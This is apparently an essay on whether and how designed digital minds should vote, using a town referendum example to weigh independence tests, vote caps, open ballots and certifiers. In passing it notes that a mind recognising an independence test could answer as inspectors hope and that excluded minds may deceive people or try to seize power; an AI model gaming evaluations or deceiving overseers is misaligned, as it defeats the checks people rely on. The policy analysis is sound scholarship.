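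Only the origin test can rely mainly on evidence about the creator, so inspectors need not read the voter's thoughts. It would catch a firm whose training plan included support for the proposal, but not one that gave its minds a political leaning by accident, as fine-tuning on ordinary business advice can do, even though the votes might be the same. Bales suspects that a mind can remain autonomous if its creator chooses goals for the mind's own flourishing and leaves it substantial freedom in pursuing them. That exception is sensible, but any firm could write a memo claiming that it chose a goal, such as economic growth, for its minds' own flourishing.

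Emulations are an especially hard case for the origin test. A firm could scan 1,000 people who already supported it and leave the emulations unedited. Their opinions would all have come from ordinary human lives, yet the firm would have secured their votes as surely as if it had trained them. Inspectors therefore have to check how the creator selected its minds as well as how it shaped them.

The revision test draws on Mele's idea that people were compelled to have a desire if they are "practically unable to shed" it. Inspectors could put strong opposing arguments to the voter on a neutral host and give it time to think. They would also have to decide how often it should change its mind. If each of 60 designed supporters had a 1 per cent chance of giving up the firm's view in a year, all of them could in principle revise it, but the firm would expect to lose fewer than one a year.

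Some values should be hard to give up. Bales notes that humans arguably cannot shed their desires for food and warmth, and few people would want a voter that could easily talk itself into cruelty. The test makes more sense for a disputed policy than for basic morality. Even then, a loyal human partisan might do badly, so inspectors would need to give human volunteers the same test before deciding what counted as unusually rigid.

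To test whether a voter responds to reasons, inspectors could show it two versions of the town's proposal, one granting a building permit to the firm and the other granting it to a rival on the same terms. A voter that supports only the firm's version is probably loyal to the firm. Inspectors could then add evidence that the building would pollute the town's water, increasing the predicted damage until the voter changed its answer. They could also tell the voter that the firm now opposed the project, in which case a voter loyal to the firm, such as Jeeves, would change sides immediately.

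A firm could prepare for this test by giving its minds a general preference for jobs over clean water. The minds would then treat the two companies alike but still support the firm whenever it wanted to build. They might even oppose it on a few small matters. A mind that recognised the test could also give the answers the inspectors hoped for, and AI models already show signs of suspecting that some tests are artificial.

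In an exposure test, an independent body could check that a voter had spent, say, a year talking to people and reading material its creator had not chosen. But this would prove little if the creator had taught the voter to dismiss critics. A creator could also expose many copies of a voter to outside views and register only those that still agreed with the creator, and every registered copy would pass the test.

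The exposure and revision tests should be used together, since the first shows what a voter encountered and the second shows whether it could have made a difference. The reasons test gives the most direct evidence of how a voter decides now, and the origin test of what its creator was trying to do. A creator could fake a pass on any one test fairly easily. Passing all four without giving its minds some real freedom would be harder, though probably not impossible for a creator that can rerun the tests on copies.

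No democracy makes human voters pass such tests, and many sincere people would fail at least one. How election rules should treat a digital voter that fails is a separate question. A more basic problem is that a firm can control a group without controlling any particular member of it.

### A small tilt across many minds

Suppose the firm replaces the town's digital voters with minds built so that 46 per cent support it instead of 40 per cent. The firm then gains 60 votes and wins by 5,010 to 4,990, although most of these minds still vote against it.

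The table treats the human vote as fixed and assumes that each digital mind decides independently, with the stated chance of supporting the firm.

| Chance that each mind supports the firm | Average result, for and against | Chance that the firm wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 4,950 to 5,050 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| 44% | 4,990 to 5,010 | 25% |
| 46% | 5,010 to 4,990 | 73% |
| 48% | 5,030 to 4,970 | 97% |

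An inspector who tested these minds one at a time might find nothing wrong. Most of them disagree with their creator, and all of them could be open to argument, read what they like and give good reasons for their votes. The firm would have had 400 supporters without the tilt, so only 60 of its 460, about 13 per cent, are extra. If the firm made every mind slightly more favourable, nobody could identify which 60 voters it had converted.

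An auditor could look for the tilt by comparing the firm's minds with similar minds that lack it. With 100 minds in each group, the expected difference would be 6 percentage points, but chance alone would typically produce about 7. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the tilt by the usual statistical standard, the auditor would need about 1,060 minds in each group, and the whole town has only 1,000 digital voters. Rerunning each mind many times would measure its leanings more precisely, but it would also produce the list of likely votes that the safeguards against rehearsal are meant to prevent.

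A larger digital population would make the problem worse. If the town had 10,000 digital voters and the firm were still losing by 100 votes, it would need to switch just over half a percent of their votes. Detecting a tilt that small would take about 150,000 minds in each group. The firm's records might be better evidence, since a plan to raise support by half a point would be suspicious even if no voter seemed unusual.

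The auditor also has to decide what the minds would have been like without the tilt. Shulman and Bostrom's point about defaults implies that there may be no neutral version to compare them with. The original 40 per cent also resulted from the firm's choices. An auditor could use as a baseline an earlier edition from before the firm had any interest in the permit, or minds from several competing creators, but those would have leanings of their own.

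The auditor could compare the digital minds with the town's human voters, 50.6 per cent of whom support the firm. By that standard, the original digital minds were biased against the firm, and the tilted ones are still slightly biased against it. The firm could then truthfully tell the auditor that it had made its minds more representative of the town.

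## Choosing voting rules when independence cannot be shown

The town must decide who may vote and how much each vote counts, even if it cannot tell whether the firm has biased its minds. As Bostrom and Shulman described, it has to choose between changing one-person-one-vote and regulating the making of minds.

If the town did neither, whoever made the most voters would win its elections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to the minds that copied themselves fastest. A single mind that doubled its numbers every day would have 16,384 copies after two weeks, more than all the voters in the town. Having children would be a slower and less reliable way for a political party to gain votes, because the children couldn't vote for 18 years and some would disagree with the party.

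### Withholding the vote from dependents

One old way to deal with dependent voters is to deny them the vote. In 1647, officers and soldiers of the army that had defeated King Charles I met at Putney, near London, to debate who should elect Parliament. Colonel Thomas Rainsborough argued that even the poorest man should have a say in choosing his government. Maximilian Petty also wanted many more men to vote, but he would have excluded servants, apprentices and people living on alms because they "depend upon the will of other men". He thought a master's vote already represented his servants and apprentices.

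The eighteenth-century jurist Blackstone defended property qualifications in a similar way in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. He thought that everyone, however poor, should have a vote if everyone could vote freely. But people with "no will of their own" would vote under somebody's influence, which would give a rich man more than his share of power. On this view, excluding fifty obedient tenants protects the landlord's independent neighbour, who has only one vote.

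English law treated wives similarly. A married woman's legal identity largely merged with her husband's, and opponents of women's suffrage argued that he voted for them both. In 1869 Parliament let women who paid local taxes vote in town elections, but a court ruled in 1872 that the law did not cover married women, so a woman could lose her vote by marrying.

The obvious objection to excluding dependent voters is that it penalizes them for their patrons' power. In Ireland after 1793, landlords created voters by granting poor tenants leases that met the property requirement of forty shillings. The landlords expected obedience, but in 1826 and 1828 many of these tenants defied them and voted for candidates who supported allowing Catholics to sit in Parliament. In 1829 Parliament agreed to admit Catholics and raised the property requirement to ten pounds, so the tenants lost their votes soon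 after many of them had shown they could vote independently. The Irish county electorate fell from about 216,000 to 37,000.

Bradley and Saad include disenfranchisement among ten wrongs that a company commits against Emma, the emulation in their story. Emma has abilities like an ordinary adult's but no say in the laws she lives under. The company does not let her develop political views, because it wants a product that will not anger any users. It also deletes beliefs it dislikes, such as her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. If an electorate then refused Emma a vote because the company had tampered with her mind, it would wrong her a second time, and the company would lose nothing.

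The risk of giving a company thousands of votes is a good reason to turn away 20,000 minds that it registers the week before an election, but closing the register before then would also keep them out, without the permanent class of non-voters that exclusion creates. In the town, barring the digital minds would let the firm win the referendum, because most of the human voters favour it.

### Which minds could qualify

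An electorate might also exclude a digital mind for reasons unrelated to dependence. Political theorists usually define the electorate as either everyone whose interests a decision affects or everyone who is subject to the law. Taken literally, both definitions are too broad, because political decisions affect trees and rivers, and some legal systems treat rivers as legal persons. Each therefore needs a further condition about what kind of being can belong.

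One such condition is political standing, which a being has if its interests matter politically for its own sake. A program that pursues a goal has interests only in the thin sense that a plant does. The capacity for conscious experience is a more plausible requirement, though many animals and young children would also meet it.

The other condition is political agency, the capacity to form political judgements and act on them. A demanding version of the view that everyone subject to the law should vote requires a voter to be a legal person who can follow the law and judge whether its authority is legitimate. An AI might learn to follow rules long before it could judge legitimacy, which takes moral understanding.

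A reasonable rule would require both standing and agency. It would exclude an AI that could suffer but not understand an election, and one that could reason about politics but had no interests of its own. A designed voter could meet both conditions and still vote as its creator intended, so they show only whether a mind has a claim to vote, not whether it would vote independently.

### Waiting periods and tests

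An electorate could accept that claim but delay the right to vote. Every democracy makes people wait until they are old enough, by which time most have spent years among people other than their parents. A digital mind could likewise spend time on a neutral host, away from its creator, before registering. If hosting cost $1 an hour, a year would cost $8,760 for each mind, or $8.76 million for all 1,000 in the town, and the town could charge this to the creator.

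The law would have to measure this period in calendar time, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would get through 18 years in less than a week, perhaps in contact only with its own copies. Even a long calendar period would only stop the creator from giving new instructions, and a preference the creator had designed into the mind could survive it.

The commission could instead require each mind to pass the tests of independence. But Lever (2012) argues in *Privacy and Democracy* that democratic citizens are entitled to vote whether or not others approve of their likely choices, and without having to demonstrate special virtues. On that principle, a digital mind can reasonably ask why it must prove that it is open to argument when human partisans don't have to.

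The history of voter tests is also discouraging. Mississippi's registrars could ask applicants to interpret a section of the state constitution, and they chose the section and judged the answer. Fewer than 7 per cent of the state's eligible Black residents were registered before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests, and about 60 per cent were registered by 1967. Violence and intimidation had also kept people from registering, but the tests let officials reject applicants while appearing to follow a neutral rule.

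A firm with enough hardware could keep submitting minds until enough passed. Suppose the test stops nine out of ten minds that the firm controls. The firm needs 101 extra supporters to overcome its 100-vote deficit, so it would have to submit about 1,010 minds, which would make the scheme ten times as expensive but not prevent it.

Using the tests to license creators would be fairer. If a large share of a creator's minds failed, the commission could stop that creator from registering more, while those already on the register kept their votes. Most of the penalty would then fall on the creator, and a single wrong result would matter much less.

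### Regulating who makes voters

Rules on creating minds apply before there is a voter to disenfranchise. Bostrom and Shulman argue that because digital minds are so easy to copy, they may need different rules on reproduction from otherwise equivalent biological minds. Bostrom and Shulman would also prefer new minds whose preferences, taken together, do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population. That would help people live together, but a government could use the same principle to block the creation of any mind likely to vote against it.

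A ban on political design would avoid that danger if it applied equally to supporters of every party. Creators would have to disclose what they were trying to achieve, and employees could report a secret plan. But like the origin test, the ban would miss a political leaning that the creator did not intend.

Officials can limit how many voters each creator registers without judging the creator's motives. If each creator could register only ten new voters a year in the town, the firm would need eleven years to add 101 supporters. The limit would also restrict creators with no political aims, but they could still make as many short-lived or non-voting minds as other laws allowed.

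Legislators could also extend the ban on vote-buying, since the present American wording targets payments to voters. A firm that builds a voter pays its engineers and the electricity company, but the voter receives nothing in exchange for its vote and promises nothing. A prosecutor might argue that the firm pays the voter by keeping it running, but the firm could answer that it runs all its minds regardless of how they vote.

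An English Act of 1696 came closer. Landowners in England also made voters, by dividing property among their dependents so that each held just enough to qualify. The Act declared such transfers void if their purpose was to multiply votes, so nobody had to show that the landowner had told the new voters what to do. A modern version could make it an offence to create, copy, finance or register voters in order to change the result of an election.

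The old law was hard to enforce because landowners could describe the transfers as ordinary business, and they were still making voters in the nineteenth century. The firm would similarly claim that it needed workers, so the offence would work best alongside a limit on numbers.

The law would still have to decide how to treat illegally made minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass-replication might have less political power than similar minds made lawfully, to reduce the incentive to make them. They think this could be compatible with equal moral status. But it would again punish the voter for what the creator did. The town could instead refuse the permit to any firm that had made voters to obtain it, which would remove the firm's reason for making them without reducing the voters' political power.

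### Sharing or capping votes by creator

If a creator has already made many voters, the law could limit their combined weight. One way is to divide a vote whenever a voter is copied, so that the original and the copy have half each. The total stays the same however many copies there are, but each of 100 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, even after decades of separate life.

Another version gives each creator a fixed total voting weight and divides it equally among that creator's minds. A distant precedent is the City of London, the capital's financial district, where businesses appoint voters for local elections and the number of voters rises more slowly than the workforce. A business with more than 50 workers appoints ten voters, plus one for every 50 workers beyond the first 50, so a business with 1,000 workers appoints 29.

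The table applies different caps to the firm's 1,000 digital voters.

| Combined weight of the digital votes | Human majority the firm could overturn if it controlled them all | Result if every mind votes freely |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1,000 (no cap) | Under 1,000 | Firm loses by 100 |
| 500 | Under 500 | Tie |
| 250 | Under 250 | Firm wins by 50 |
| 29 | Under 29 | Firm wins by about 94 |
| 0 (no vote) | None | Firm wins by 100 |

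A cap limits the damage from a captured bloc without anyone having to prove that the firm controls it. But when the minds are voting freely, the cap reduces the influence of those who disagree with their creator, which helps the creator in the example in the last column.

The only good argument for a cap is therefore that it insures against control by one patron. That argument has no bearing on how much a digital mind's opinion is worth. The commission should relax the cap as evidence of independence builds up. It would also need to trace ownership, since a firm with ten subsidiaries could otherwise claim a separate cap for each one.

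### Representation without a vote

A legislature could hear from digital minds without letting them decide anything. The US House of Representatives has non-voting members for the District of Columbia and five territories. They can speak, introduce bills and vote in committee, but cannot vote on a bill's final passage. In New Zealand, two people speak for the Whanganui River, which a 2017 law made a legal person. The government appoints one, and Māori tribes with interests in the river appoint the other.

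*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that digital beings with genuine moral standing should have some political representation. A delegate could represent minds that have interests but no political judgement, or those still in a waiting period. If the firm came to control the delegate, it would gain little more than another lobbyist.

Politicians can safely ignore people who cannot vote them out. Mill wrote that people's interests are secure only if those people are able and willing to stand up for them. American colonists had already rejected the British claim that Parliament "virtually" represented them even though they elected none of its members.

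The delegate would be harder to ignore with added legal powers to sue operators, inspect their premises and delay for several months any decision that affected digital minds. These powers would prevent neglect, but they would still be a poor substitute for a vote if the minds were capable of using one. Permanent exclusion from voting could also be dangerous for humans, since minds that can pursue their aims openly may have less reason to deceive people or try to seize power.

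### Voting in the open

If nothing can stop an operator from reading its voters' minds, a secret ballot hides their votes from everyone except the operator. Publishing the votes would at least let auditors see them too. Suppose the firm deleted 20 digital voters after the referendum, and the public record showed that all 20 had voted No. If 60 per cent of the digital voters had voted No, choosing 20 at random would produce this result only about once in 30,000 times.

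Supporters of open voting usually defend it for a different reason. Mill thought voters hold power over other people and must use it for the public good, as jurors do. He concluded that they should vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". He accepted secrecy where intimidation was a serious danger, but believed this danger had largely passed in England.

The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived this argument in 1990. They thought that people who had to vote in front of others would choose in a way they could defend. Vandamme's *Voting Secrecy and the Right to Justification* (2017) describes their compromise, in which supporters of different candidates would use different booths so that friends who went to the polls together could see one another's choices. Vandamme objects that people might go with friends who agree with them.

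Engelen and Nys (2013), in *Against the Secret Ballot*, call the secret ballot "second-best at best". As Vandamme explains, they would keep the vote secret but pick about one voter in a hundred afterwards to attend a small assembly, which would reveal their votes and ask for their reasons. Everyone would vote knowing they might have to justify their choice. Vandamme doubts that a 1 per cent chance would change many votes, and fears that a higher chance would keep people at home.

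Even a 1 per cent chance of exposure may be too much for a dependent voter. If the patron punishes every disobedient vote it discovers, a tenant with $5,000 to lose faces an expected loss of $50, and still does better to vote freely if doing so is worth $200 to them. A mind that also values voting freely at $200 but has $50,000 to lose faces an expected loss of $500, and does better to obey.

In *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, Lever (2007) rejects Mill's idea that voters are trustees. Lever argues that trustees normally act for people who cannot act for themselves, but a voter's fellow citizens have votes of their own. Lever also thinks Mill blurs the difference between citizens and legislators, who hold much more power and should have to account for it. Mill worried that if voting were a right, people could sell their votes, but Lever replies that a right need not include permission to sell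 it.

In the later article, Lever adds that public shaming most harms people who are unpopular, poor or shy, regardless of what they have done wrong. Lever's distinction between citizens and legislators also suggests that in the town, the firm should have to explain itself in public rather than the digital voters, because each of them has one vote among 10,000 while the firm may control 1,000.

Manin, in *Open Voting in General Elections*, doubts that the general public would do much checking. Nobody can look through millions of votes, so people would look up their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and candidates would check whether the voters they had paid had voted as agreed. If the voter were a digital mind, its operator would be the one most interested in checking its vote.

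This also weakens the auditing argument for open voting. Open votes could expose a firm that punished its opponents, but if the threat worked, everyone would obey and there would be no deletions to investigate. So open voting is worth considering only if private hosting and every other way of hiding the vote have failed. Johnson and Orr's *Should Secret Voting Be Mandatory?* instead argues for making both voting and secrecy compulsory. That would make it harder for an operator to keep opponents from voting unnoticed, but it would also make every designed supporter vote.

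*Open-Secret Voting* (Vermeule, 2015) proposes holding both an open and a secret vote, so that a group in effect gives a second opinion on its own decision. The town could use a version of this to detect pressure. If the digital minds backed the firm by 900 to 100 in an open trial vote but opposed it by 600 to 400 in secret, somebody had probably frightened them. The comparison would not detect designed voters, because they would vote the same way both times.

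### The certifier and the state

All of these rules require somebody to decide which minds qualify, who created them or who speaks for them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines a similar problem in AI systems meant to follow the combined values of society. The designers must first decide whose values count, and can bias the result by including only their allies. Society's combined values cannot settle whom to include, because that must be decided before the values can be combined. A referendum on whether digital minds may vote has the same problem, since the town must first decide whether they may vote in that referendum.

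A commission that favoured the firm could win it the permit vote by rejecting 101 of the firm's 600 digital opponents, and each rejection might look reasonable on its own.

The danger is greater when the state is the operator. A government might run digital minds as clerks, police officers or soldiers. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes. Dictators today depend on human supporters, who can desert, but loyal AI could end that dependence. A government that runs digital minds might also write the election rules, certify its own minds as independent and control the police who would investigate a complaint.

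Governments also tend to win more elections when they can see how people vote. Vandamme cites figures from the political scientist Adam Przeworski showing that incumbents won 92 per cent of recorded elections with public voting and 76 per cent of those with secret voting. Countries that voted openly differed in other ways, so secrecy may explain only part of the gap.

Democracies already differ on whether people who work for the state may vote. Colombia does not let serving soldiers and police officers vote. The United States lets federal employees vote, but the Hatch Act of 1939 forbids officials to use their authority to influence elections. The American rule is fairer because it restricts officials and leaves employees' votes alone. It would be much harder to enforce if the government could read and reset its employees' minds, so the hosts and certifiers for state-run minds would have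 to be outside the government's control. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise AI security forces to prevent coups. Joint supervision would also suit an electorate that included those forces.

### How designed voters could make the rules permanent

Voters designed by a creator could also vote on the rules that limit creators. To influence those votes, the creator would only need to give the voters a preference for keeping the electoral law as it is, even if they disagreed with the creator about everything else.

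The table shows how many such voters a creator would have to add to the town's 10,000 to block an amendment if everyone votes.

| Votes needed to amend | Designed voters needed if all 10,000 others want the change | If 2,000 of the others oppose it |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than half | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| At least two-thirds | 5,001 | 2,001 |
| At least three-quarters | 3,334 | 667 |

Constitutions often protect rights from a temporary majority by requiring a large majority for amendments. The same requirement lets a creator block reform with fewer designed voters. If the creator's minds were registered under a weak rule, they could then prevent the town from strengthening it.

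Human voters also entrench laws, but they die, and later generations often disagree with them. If an operator kept restarting voters like Shulman's loyal emulations from one saved state, they would defend the same law indefinitely.

This makes entrenchment tempting even for people with good intentions. A society might want a bloc of voters that would always defend minority rights, but if it were mistaken about what those rights require, the bloc would defend the mistake. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, particularly choices that could remove the will to reverse them.

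### Divided certification, appeals and expiry dates

One way to limit a certifier's power is to divide it among several bodies. Suppose the firm has an independent 20 per cent chance of capturing each of three certifiers, and any certifier it does not capture judges every mind correctly.

| Approvals a voter needs | Chance the firm can register minds it controls | Chance it can keep opponents off |
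|---|---:|---:|
| One of three | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Requiring every certifier to agree lets one captured body disenfranchise the firm's opponents. A two-thirds rule is a better compromise if wrongly excluding a voter is as bad as wrongly admitting one. The bodies would need separate funding and appointments, because the rule performs much worse if capturing one body makes it easier to capture the rest.

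They would also need a test that all sides trust. Bostrom and Shulman consider a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between rivals. The rivals could build one together, but the more capable side might hide a flaw in it. To avoid this, the less capable side could design the system and the more capable side could inspect it. If the town wrote the test and the firm inspected it, however, the firm could train its minds to pass. The certifiers would therefore have to choose the questions at random from a very large set.

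Appeals can correct mistakes about individual minds. A rejected mind may depend on its operator even to send a message, so an independent advocate should be able to appeal on its behalf. The mind could cast a provisional ballot while it waited for the court's decision. Appeals would be less effective against a certifier that was slightly harsher to one side in thousands of cases, unless the court could examine all the certifier's decisions together.

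Voting rules can have expiry dates because they may turn out to be wrong. The American ban on literacy tests began in 1965 as a five-year measure for certain states. Congress extended it to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975, after seeing how it worked. An electorate could similarly adopt its first rules for digital voters for eight years and then vote on whether to renew them.

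Designed voters could take part in that vote too. The town could require separate majorities of its human and digital voters, as Switzerland requires majorities of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution. Neither group could then impose new rules on the other. Officials would have to count the digital votes separately, which puts their secrecy at risk, so they should announce only whether each group had reached a majority. But with only one operator in the town, that firm might control the digital majority and so be able to veto new rules.

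What happens if the vote fails therefore matters a great deal. If digital minds lost the franchise, human voters could disenfranchise them by refusing to renew the rules. If registration became unrestricted, the firm could gain voters by blocking renewal. A safer default would let every registered voter keep its vote but stop new digital minds from registering until both groups agreed on new rules. The firm could not then gain voters by causing a deadlock, though it would keep any advantage it already had among registered voters.
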